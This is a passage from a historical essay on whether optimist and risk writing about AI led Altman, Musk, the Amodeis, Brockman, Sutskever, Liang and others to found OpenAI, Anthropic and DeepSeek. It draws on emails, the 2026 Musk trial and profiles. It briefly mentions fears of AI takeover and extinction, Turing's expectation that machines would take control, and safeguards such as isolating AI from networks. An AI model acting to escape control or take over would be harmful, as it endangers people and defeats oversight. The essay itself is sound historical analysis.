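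A year later Altman published two more posts, which a LessWrong user reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that it could wipe people out without hating them, just as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He had meant to write only about what to do, but people who read his drafts convinced him to explain the fear first. They included Dario Amodei, whom Altman thanked most warmly, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

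Between February 2014 and early 2015, Altman stopped thinking that a good outcome from AGI was the default, but his interest in it hardly changed. He still liked the idea of a single algorithm, and thought that people might be just "one algorithm away". He still listed benefits, including the possibility that people might upload themselves and live for ever in computers, which Kurzweil's readers would have recognised. Bostrom's book is the most likely cause of the change, given the dates, Altman's praise for it and the similarity of the arguments, though Musk's public warnings may have helped.

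The sense that AGI was getting closer came at least partly from laboratories. In a footnote, Altman wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had done better than he expected. One of his examples was software that beat people at video games it had never seen, which fits DeepMind's work on Atari games.

As a remedy, Altman wanted governments to observe the companies working on superhuman AI, pay for safety research, and require safeguards past a certain point, such as developing the AI only on computers cut off from any network. Ideally, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman machine seemed likely to be very important. One commenter on the reprint thought the posts were honest because Altman had no stake in AGI yet. That is a reasonable point, but his wish to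 speed up the good guys already left room for a laboratory run by people he trusted.

### From regulation to a laboratory

Musk replied to the May 2015 email within two hours, saying it was "Probably worth a conversation". On 24 June Altman sent him a plan for a laboratory that would aim to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world.

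The email also mentioned a letter calling for regulation. Altman suggested they hold it back until the laboratory was under way, when he would release it with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all". A few months earlier Altman's answer to the danger had been regulation, but now he put the laboratory first. The danger as he described it hadn't grown in the meantime, so fear of AGI alone doesn't explain the change. By his own account, he had concluded that nobody could stop AI and that Google should not be first. He may also have wanted to build AGI himself.

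Fear influenced the laboratory's early design. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require staff to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. A decade later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said the founders chose a non-profit because they expected to run a research laboratory and had no idea they would ever become a company. Both reasons could be true, but the 2015 emails are better evidence that safety was one of them.

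The founders said much less about danger in the announcement. Musk told Altman that the announcement's whole point was to "attract top talent", and he drafted an opening about benefiting humanity as a whole and making sure the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". Altman's version made the same two points, and neither man mentioned extinction. When Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers", he told Musk that they were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

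That may have been more than talk. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, then raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. He must have wanted something besides money, at least in the short run, but it could just as easily have been the colleagues or the freedom to publish as the safety of humanity.

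### The quarrel with Page

Musk gave a simpler account of OpenAI's origin when he testified on 28 April 2026. He said OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk also told the jury AI "could kill us all".

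The insult ended a long argument by a fire pit at one of Musk's birthday parties. As Metz and colleagues tell it, Page described a digital utopia in which humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would then destroy humanity. In Isaacson's version, which Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises, Musk argued that AI systems might replace humans entirely unless people put safeguards in place. Page evidently thought that replacement by something better need not be a tragedy. Yudkowsky had written something close to this in 2000 about his "Shiva-Singularity".

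Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, but Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, date it to Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Musk also testified that it happened in 2015. If it happened that July, Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan. The insult could have made Musk more determined or more generous, but it could not have given anyone the idea for the laboratory. If it happened in 2013, Musk did nothing about founding a laboratory for two years, until Altman wrote to him. There may have been a quarrel on both occasions.

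Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI to a dinner that Musk and Altman had with several researchers a few weeks after the 2015 party. Altman told Stratechery that people have made a myth of this dinner, and that there were many dinners that summer, including several with Musk. The emails support him, since they show that the plan was under discussion before the dinner.

Still, the quarrel probably mattered to Musk, and it complicates the dispute between Torres and the risk writers' defenders. Bill Joy had also been frightened when he heard an optimist describe a future of intelligent machines, but he asked people to stop, while Musk paid for another laboratory. Optimists can therefore draw in builders who are appalled by the future they hope for.

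### The trial

Musk had a lot to gain from his account. He was suing OpenAI, Altman and others for betraying a charity, and he sought more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. He also wanted Altman off OpenAI's board (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). In 2023 he had started a competitor, xAI. His case was stronger if OpenAI had begun with his fear for humanity, because its later pursuit of profit would then look like a betrayal of the purpose he had funded. Isaacson and the Times had both published the story in 2023, before he sued, so he didn't invent it for the trial. But Isaacson had interviewed Musk, so the biography and the testimony are not independent.

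OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "sour grapes" after a lost power struggle. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt accepted that AGI might be dangerous but attacked Musk's motives, implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in control. Musk had testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

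Savitt also questioned Musk about emails from before the founding in which he considered an ordinary for-profit company. In one, from November 2015, Musk told Altman that a standard corporation with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. This is hard to reconcile with his testimony that the builders of AGI should have no need to make money. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that OpenAI's other founders, including Altman, said Musk had known of the company's plans all along. Their answer concerned the later move to a for-profit structure, so it neither confirms nor contradicts what Musk said about Page.

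Private emails are better evidence than the testimony of people with billions of dollars at stake. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk and Altman during negotiations over a new company. They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", that Musk himself feared Hassabis might create one, and that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator. They were among the people who worked most closely with Altman, but nearly two years after the founding they still did not know what he wanted. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals.

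OpenAI says that Musk left when he didn't get majority equity and full control. Musk testified that other shareholders would eventually have diluted his majority. Even if OpenAI is right, a wish for control does not prove that his fear was fake, since someone who believes AGI could end humanity has an extra reason to want to control it. Musk also had no obvious reason to pretend when he told Brockman in February 2016, in a private email about how much to pay researchers, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

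The trial ended on 18 May 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The time limit for suing was three years. As Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not show whether Musk told the truth about why OpenAI began. Musk said he would appeal.

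### Where each motive came from

The table shows what Musk and Altman wrote about each motive at the time.

| Date | Document | Fear of AGI | Fear of Google or a few people controlling it | Desire to build it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2014 | Altman's first post | None | None | Strong interest, no plan |
| August 2014 | Musk's tweets | "more dangerous than nukes" | None | None |
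| Early 2015 | Altman's two posts | "greatest threat" | Unnamed "bad guys" | "speed up the good guys" |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman to Musk | Asks whether anyone can stop AI | "someone other than Google" | A "Manhattan Project" |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman to Musk | Safety a "first-class requirement" | Prefers a "distributed" future | "create the first general AI" |
| 8 December 2015 | Musk's draft announcement | None | Power "not overly concentrated" | "advancing digital intelligence" |
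| 22 February 2016 | Musk to Brockman | "really bad news" if DeepMind wins | DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" | "Whatever it takes" to hire talent |

Altman probably got his fear of AGI from risk writing. Musk had already got his from Hassabis, and the books he read in 2014 seem to have strengthened it and given him something to recommend to others.

The fear of Google came mainly from events. Google had bought DeepMind, which kept making progress, and Musk knew and disliked Page's views. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind succeeding rose every year and would likely pass 10 per cent within two or three years. But people fear that a company's lead in a technology will bring dictatorship only if they think the lead will be decisive. Altman had praised the book in which Bostrom set out the argument that a lead in AI could be decisive, so this fear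 probably owes something to risk writing too.

OpenAI's original plan addressed the fear of Google much better than it addressed Bostrom's fear. Altman argued that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check, while nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than everything else. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* reprints his words along with an objection from the blog Slate Star Codex, first published under the same title in 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. The blogger allowed that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", in which a machine quickly goes from feeble to superhuman. In that case, the machine itself is the danger, whoever owns it, and publishing the design helps the least careful builder.

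The founders read this objection. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, sent the essay to Musk and warned him that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, openness would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". This piece of risk writing led OpenAI's leaders to explain when they would stop publishing, but none of them saw it as a reason to abandon the project.

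Altman later gave risk writing more credit than this. In his February 2023 post he said Yudkowsky's work had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The claim about DeepMind has the best support, since Metz and colleagues also report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Altman's 2014 post shows his interest in AGI but doesn't mention Yudkowsky, and neither do the 2015 emails in which he and Musk planned OpenAI. Yudkowsky could still have influenced the decision indirectly, through Muehlhauser's comments or through Bostrom, who drew on his work. But Altman's praise, which included the suggestion that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, is weak evidence. Yudkowsky was among OpenAI's harshest critics, and Altman could embarrass him by thanking him for it, without hurting himself.

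### Did they want AGI already?

Defenders of the risk writers can object that Altman and the researchers he hired wanted to build AGI before they read any warnings. On this view, the warnings affected when OpenAI opened and what form it took, but not whether they wanted to build AGI.

The objection is mostly right about Altman. He told Stratechery in 2025 that he had worked in an AI laboratory as an undergraduate and had always thought AI "the coolest thing". He also said that he had looked for AGI projects to fund at Y Combinator, and had found one or two besides DeepMind. By 2025 AGI was his company's whole purpose, which gave him a reason to present his interest as lifelong. But he had already mentioned his time in Stanford's AI laboratory in 2015, and his 2014 post shows that his enthusiasm came before his fear. Many of the researchers had also been working on neural networks for years,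 and could have continued at Google or Facebook for more money. Their reasons for joining OpenAI therefore don't explain why they went into AI.

The objection doesn't apply to Musk. There is no sign that he wanted to build AGI before Hassabis frightened him, and he invested in DeepMind because of that fear. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, which made him its main early funder. He had also insisted that the founders announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Musk is the clearest example in OpenAI's history of someone who funded AGI because of warnings about it, although the first warning came over lunch from Hassabis, who was building AGI himself.

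Without the risk writers, Altman would probably still have backed some AGI research. Y Combinator was already funding ambitious scientific companies, and he has described OpenAI as one of six research projects there. But the laboratory might have started later and been smaller and less concerned with safety. Whether Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, would have funded it depends on where Hassabis got his remark about Mars. If Hassabis thought of it himself, Musk might have feared AGI and mistrusted Page even without Bostrom's writing. If Hassabis got it from Legg or Yudkowsky, Musk's alarm came indirectly from the risk writers.

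## Anthropic: an optimist book first, safety concerns later

Kurzweil seems to have first interested Dario Amodei in AI, about fifteen years before Amodei started Anthropic. Amodei commented on the drafts of Altman's 2015 warnings and joined OpenAI in 2016. He left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other colleagues, because he thought very large AI systems were about to work and did not trust the people he was building them with.

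### The book and the years after it

According to a 2025 profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, Daniela Amodei remembers her brother Dario first becoming interested in AI at college, after he read *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil's book came out in 2005 and Dario graduated in 2006, so he must have read it when it was new. Daniela was only about eighteen then, and she was recalling someone else's reading twenty years later. But the two were close, and she had little reason to invent the story, since Anthropic's reputation depends on caution and Kurzweil is not known for it.

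If the book did start his interest, it didn't immediately change his work. He did a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, where he recorded signals from salamander retinas, and began his first job in AI in November 2014, at the Chinese search company Baidu. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said that as a student he had thought of going into AI but felt it wasn't really working. He changed his mind around 2012 or 2013, after seeing results such as AlexNet, a neural network that was unusually good at recognising objects in photographs. By this account, he had AI in mind for years before he could see a way to do it, which fits Daniela's memory.

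Amodei didn't mention a book in his earliest detailed account, an interview titled *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). Asked how he had got from physics to AI, he said he had wanted to understand intelligence, at first by studying the brain, and had come to think that building parts of it would teach him more. But his case for the work sounded a lot like Kurzweil's. Human intelligence had produced flight, sanitation and medicine, he argued, so a machine that exceeded it would speed all of that up. It might eventually give people complete control over their own biology and make them "whoever and whatever we want to be". He admitted that this sounded a little utopian. Such hopes were common in AI laboratories by 2017, so the resemblance only weakly supports Daniela's story.

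### His father's illness

A Big Technology profile (2025), based on more than two dozen interviews, explains Amodei's turn to AI without reference to Kurzweil. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness, and Amodei switched from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years, a new treatment had turned the illness from 50 per cent fatal to 95 per cent curable. Later, at Stanford, he studied proteins in and around tumours and found the problems "beyond human scale". They seemed to need hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI looked to him like the only technology that could fill the gap.

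On this account, the death of his father a few years before the cure taught Amodei that delay kills people, which is one of the optimists' strongest arguments. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2000, with his grandparents in mind. Amodei might therefore not have needed a book to persuade him.

The two profiles disagree about when Amodei's father, Riccardo, died. Bloomberg Businessweek says Amodei was a teenager, but Big Technology says it was 2006, when he was about 23. Big Technology is probably right, because it gives a specific year and describes the change of course that followed. If so, Amodei read Kurzweil and lost his father within a year or so, and even he might find it hard to separate their effects.

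People also remember what they were able to see. Amodei's sister remembered Kurzweil's book, while Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, told Big Technology that his father's death had shaped his life. Amodei himself gave intellectual reasons in 2017, on a podcast for people considering careers in AI. In 2025 he brought up his father while explaining why it angers him to be called a "doomer" who wants to slow things down, and the death is a powerful answer to that charge. A journalist who has found one good explanation for a life has little reason to look for another, so the fact that Big Technology's account doesn't mention Kurzweil is weak evidence that his book didn't matter.

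All four accounts agree that machine learning had begun to work. Without that progress, Amodei would probably have stayed in biology, whatever he had read at college.

### Safety without stopping

Amodei was interested in AI safety by early 2015, when he was commenting on Altman's drafts about the danger of AI. Big Technology dates his interest later, to his time at Google, where he worked after Baidu. At Google he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which tried to turn an abstract worry into problems that researchers could study in existing systems. For example, a cleaning robot with a badly specified goal might do something its makers never intended.

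He knew the risk writers' arguments and accepted some of them. He told Wiblin he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, as Bostrom feared, but he rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that it probably would. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, and said he wasn't trying to slow AI down and might even be speeding it up a little. Shane Legg had taken much the same position before he helped found DeepMind.

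In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, Hagey describes an argument in early 2016 at the San Francisco house Amodei shared with Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy connected with effective altruism. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first.

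The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that from 2018 Amodei pressed OpenAI to review research before publishing it, in case it tipped off rivals such as China to major advances. So while working at a laboratory that was trying to build AGI, he took seriously the risk that talk of powerful AI could attract competitors. That concern is close to Torres's complaint.

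### Why they left OpenAI

At Baidu, Amodei had seen speech recognition improve smoothly as his team used larger models, more data and more computing power. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Each time they doubled a model's size, its error in predicting the next word fell by about the same amount. Particular skills could still appear abruptly. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that a model with five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) always failed at adding three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion was right 70 or 80 per cent of the time.

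OpenAI gave Amodei between 50 and 60 per cent of its computing power to build GPT-3, which was a hundred times the scale of GPT-2. Its success persuaded his group that they knew roughly how to get to much more powerful AI. Kurzweil had also argued from smooth curves, but his showed the price of computing. Amodei's group had measured what a model could do with more computing power, so they could conclude that AGI might be near without relying on a futurist.

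The group's safety work was part of the same research. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation the company recorded between its founders, one recalls that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling research because they thought forecasts of AI's progress would make people take safety seriously. Another says they scaled up the models because smaller ones weren't clever enough for training with human feedback, which the group wanted for safety. These accounts support Torres's case more than anything Amodei is known to have read. Concern about safety gave very able people a reason to do research that brought powerful AI closer. But the founders were speaking years later, and their company sells large models and benefits if making them larger sounds like a safety measure.

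When the Future of Life Institute asked the Amodeis in 2022 why they had founded Anthropic, they described a "focused bet" on scale and safety together, which would be easier to make in an organisation devoted to it. In June 2026, Dario Amodei said in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that disagreements about safety alone would not have made him leave OpenAI. He left because he had come to think that people there were dishonest and didn't hold the values they professed.

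Hagey's account, based on interviews with people at both companies, adds quarrels over power and credit. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. In 2018 he agreed to stay if Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were not in charge, then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did badly. But Amodei also fought to keep Brockman off the language models, and was angry when Altman and Brockman left him out of their plans to meet Barack Obama. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman.

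Ambition and fear are hard to separate here. A man who thinks his superiors are dishonest and about to control the most powerful technology in the world may see his own promotion as a safety measure. A person who often spoke to Anthropic's founders at the time told The Information that they said Altman "will bring the end of the world", and that this made a very productive rallying cry. The founders felt about Altman much as he had felt about Google when he proposed OpenAI.

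### What drew the other founders

Few of the other founders describe being drawn in by a book. In the conversation *Building Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had known Amodei since graduate school, says he was bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei kept showing him results from AI models until he was convinced. Jack Clark was a journalist who read research papers at home, including Amodei's from Baidu, and decided that "something completely crazy" was happening. He resigned in 2016 to go into AI, although people told him it was the worst mistake of his life. Daniela had worked in international development and then at the payments company Stripe. She liked OpenAI's non-profit mission and thought the organization badly needed better management.

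One founder, an engineer, entered the field because he was worried about AI's dangers. In 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but wasn't great at mathematics, and some of the people he consulted told him he would have to be very good at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He hesitated for about six months, until OpenAI told him he could help with safety by doing engineering. He went on to work on GPT-3. He doesn't say what prompted his worry, so it can't be traced to a particular writer, but he is the kind of recruit Torres has in mind.

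Another founder had joined OpenAI because it was a non-profit where he could concentrate on safety. Concern about safety also made him reluctant to help start Anthropic, because he wasn't sure the world would be better off with more AI laboratories. He argued for a long time that the group should form a non-profit and do only safety research. He gave way because he trusted the Amodeis and accepted that they couldn't achieve their aims without a lot of capital.

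People worried about AI supplied some of that capital. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX got 13.56 per cent of the shares. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested early, but told Big Technology that he was backing Amodei more than the concept. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that the prevailing view had been that Anthropic couldn't raise the money to compete. Investors who cared about safety may have mattered more to Anthropic than Tallinn had to DeepMind, because fewer others were willing to take their place.

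### Amodei's promise and his warning

Amodei has since written both optimist and risk essays. His optimist essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), describes how, if everything goes right, AI could make scientific discovery ten times faster, help to cure most cancers and almost all infectious diseases, and eventually double the human lifespan. He also warned that AI could replace most human labour and that people would probably "have to fight to get a good outcome". His January 2026 essay is about risk, and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes its line "Humanity needs to wake up."

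Both essays largely present AGI as a prize worth pursuing. In the second, Amodei wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its successors without human help. That is a reason for alarm, but an engineer or investor could take it as a reason to hurry. The first essay describes the potential gains more fully.

There is little evidence of how either essay affected its readers. Anthropic prints pocket-sized copies of *Machines of Loving Grace* for its employees, but that doesn't show the essay drew them to the company. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have helped recruitment more. By 2025 it had hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, and some of them had criticised OpenAI or other former employers for retreating from safety promises.

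Investors seem to tolerate the warnings more than they like them. Anthropic very probably began negotiating its $30 billion funding round before the January essay, which The New Republic treated as a sales pitch, because the round came only seventeen days later. Amodei told Big Technology that he had pitched Anthropic as able to build leading models for a tenth of the usual cost. The Information reports that one fund manager wished he would "stop scaring everyone" before Anthropic went public, and that existing investors complained about his support for regulation. When a director suggested a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, Amodei refused. Some investors may still infer from the warnings that the technology is powerful, but those who complained to The Information thought he was hurting the business.

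### People who leave

In 2026 Amodei put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 per cent. He told Bloomberg Originals that Anthropic's actions lower it more than they raise it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has known Amodei for over a decade. He told The Information that few people could take the arguments about the danger seriously and then start an AI company anyway.

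Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made the opposite decision and resigned in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that he warned AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but he considered current models low-risk. Both took extinction seriously but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

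On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow Coxon's example, in a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He was addressing people who, like Anthropic's engineer, had joined a laboratory because they were worried about AGI. If many of them left, the laboratories would lose skilled builders who were also the most likely to object to something reckless. The effect on AGI's arrival would depend on how easily the companies could replace them with people who had never worried about it.

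## AGI builders with no known debt to either literature

Both literatures matter less if many people set out to build human-level AI without being influenced by optimists or risk writers. Hassabis may be one example, since his ambition seems to have come from chess, other games and Hofstadter. The founders of the field are clearer examples, because they started before Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines.

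### The founders of AI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published fifteen years before Good's paper, Turing proposed a test in which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. He doubted that anyone could write down all the rules for such a conversation, and suggested instead building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said that Turing intended the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda", to make people take seriously the fact that computers could behave intelligently.

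Turing also considered the objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people should hope they are impossible. According to the online summary *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011), he thought this too trivial to need an answer. Dreadful consequences would not make such machines impossible, but they could be a good reason not to build them.

A year later he took the danger more seriously. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, he said that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could control it by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk around then, he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take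 control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He didn't urge anyone to hurry or to stop. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but said they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten men spend two months the following summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the slowness of computers was a smaller obstacle than their own inability to write the programs. They also guessed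 that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, which is the starting point of Good's intelligence explosion. But they listed self-improvement as one of seven research topics, and wrote nothing about the benefits or harms of such a machine.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other pioneers, were bolder about dates. In a 1957 speech they wrote together, Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces his forecasts that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, and that a computer would become world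 chess champion, which took forty years.

Simon was addressing specialists in operations research, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. He told them that their methods had helped factory managers and production-scheduling clerks more than vice-presidents, whose problems were often too vague to calculate. Machines that could handle vague problems would therefore be useful to business, a modest version of the claim that AGI would be valuable. In a 1961 survey of the field, Minsky looked ahead to an era "quite possibly dominated" by problem-solving machines, which a reader could find either hopeful or worrying.

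The founders' interest had several sources. Newell's came partly from the mathematician George Polya, who taught rules of thumb for solving problems. Laird and Rosenbloom report in *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992) that Newell, as a first-year physics student, took every class Polya taught. Simon recalled in *Creative Computing* (1983) that in 1955 he, Newell and a few others decided there were "some more interesting things" to do with computers. McCarthy, looking back in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), wrote that thoughts about thinking machines were already old, and put religion first among their sources.

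These cases show that the ambition to build human-level machines can arise without Good, Vinge, Kurzweil or anyone who warned against them. They are weaker evidence about the 2000s, when most AI researchers had given up on that goal and a student could no longer easily pick it up from a professor. Some of the ambition survived through the optimists. Kurzweil was one of Minsky's students, according to Inverse's *Marvin Minsky*, so part of his apparent influence on Legg or Amodei may be the ambition of AI's founders, passed on through him.

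### Brockman and the reading group

Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, seems at first to owe his interest to Turing alone. On his blog, he recalls reading Turing's 1950 paper in a gap year after high school, while he was learning to program. He liked the idea of writing code that could understand something its author didn't. He built a chatbot that could talk convincingly about the weather, but gave up when he found that no existing technique would make it really work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that when he asked his Harvard professors about AI research, they showed him language programs full of hand-written rules. He could see that this was not what Turing had been talking about, and went to work for Stripe instead.

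New results revived his interest. He kept seeing posts about uses of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. AI Engineer (2025) dates these posts to 2013 and 2014. He asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions and kept meeting his smartest friends from college, which he took as a strong sign that something was happening.

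By 2015, though, Brockman was also running a weekly reading group at Stripe on AI safety. Its members discussed writings they found online, which he remembers as "very cool thought experiments". He decided that if he could make AI go even slightly better, nothing else he did with his career would matter as much. He then left Stripe, talked to Altman and helped start OpenAI.

That takes Brockman out of the comparison group. He doesn't name the writers he read, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written much of what was then available. He had wanted to build thinking machines since his gap year, so the warnings can't have given him that wish. They do seem to have given him a reason to act on it in 2015, which supports Torres. Brockman was speaking in 2026, when OpenAI's critics were questioning its commitment to safety, so he had a motive to bring up the reading group. He also gave other reasons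 for leaving Stripe, including a feeling that it would now succeed with or without him and an old wish to start a company.

### Sutskever and Page

Ilya Sutskever came to AI through programming and questions about the mind. Kalvapalle (2025) reports that computers enchanted him when he first saw one at age five. In U of T Magazine's *Heard It Through the AI*, he recalled thinking as a teenager about consciousness and souls, and being struck that "humans clearly learn, computers clearly don't". He entered the University of Toronto from eleventh grade and sought out Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, with whom he worked for more than ten years. When Haikara asked what had sparked his interest in AI, in *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, he again talked about learning to program when he was young. He names no book in any of these accounts. All three come from his old university,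 which has an interest in promoting such stories about its alumni, but he has told much the same story each time.

Sutskever met the warnings later. Brockman wrote on his blog that he and Sutskever attended an August 2015 dinner where Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision of building safe AI", and by January 2016 Sutskever was answering the Slate Star Codex essay against openness. In 2023 he told an interviewer that his new focus was preventing a superintelligence from going rogue, as Fortune (2023) reported. He therefore doesn't belong in this group either, although he had chosen his field long before he met the warnings. They could have influenced his move from Google to OpenAI, which he told Haikara was "an extremely difficult decision", but not the earlier work on neural networks that made Altman want to recruit him.

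The evidence about Larry Page is thinner. Hodson reports that Page's father, Carl, studied neural networks in the 1960s, and that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. If he meant it, he had the ambition before Kurzweil's 2005 book and before anyone was warning loudly about AI. But founders often describe their companies as steps in a grand plan, and Hodson doesn't quote Page's words or give a date. Kurzweil later went to work at Google, and the digital utopia that Page defended in his quarrel with Musk resembles Kurzweil's. Page therefore doesn't belong in this group either, though he may have had the idea before he knew Kurzweil.

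### Liang's curiosity

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is the best remaining example. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reports that Liang was already convinced AI would change the world when he was studying it at Zhejiang University, a belief few people shared in 2008. A friend who later founded the drone maker DJI asked him to help build flying machines, but he declined. He tried AI in one industry after another until it worked in finance, where he started High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer.

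Liang told Yu that AlexNet began a new era for people in the field in 2012, and that GPT-3 made the direction clear in 2020. High-Flyer owned about 100 graphics chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 by 2021, when it spent a billion yuan on a single computing cluster. One of his business partners recalled in Fortune (2025) that he "couldn't articulate his vision" for a cluster that size beyond saying he wanted to build it and that it would change the game.

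Yu suggested that the chips might have been for predicting prices. Liang replied that a few would have been enough for that, and said his main reason was curiosity about the limits of AI. He wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking is essentially a language process, which would mean a language model could develop into AGI. Sounding like a pure researcher helps him hire other researchers, so he has an interest in giving this account. But he bought the chips before ChatGPT made such purchases fashionable, and the purchase is better evidence of what he wanted than anything he said in 2023.

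A year later he gave Yu another reason, that China should contribute original technology to the world instead of copying it. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of that interview, notes that the company's mission statement mentions only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", and not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity.

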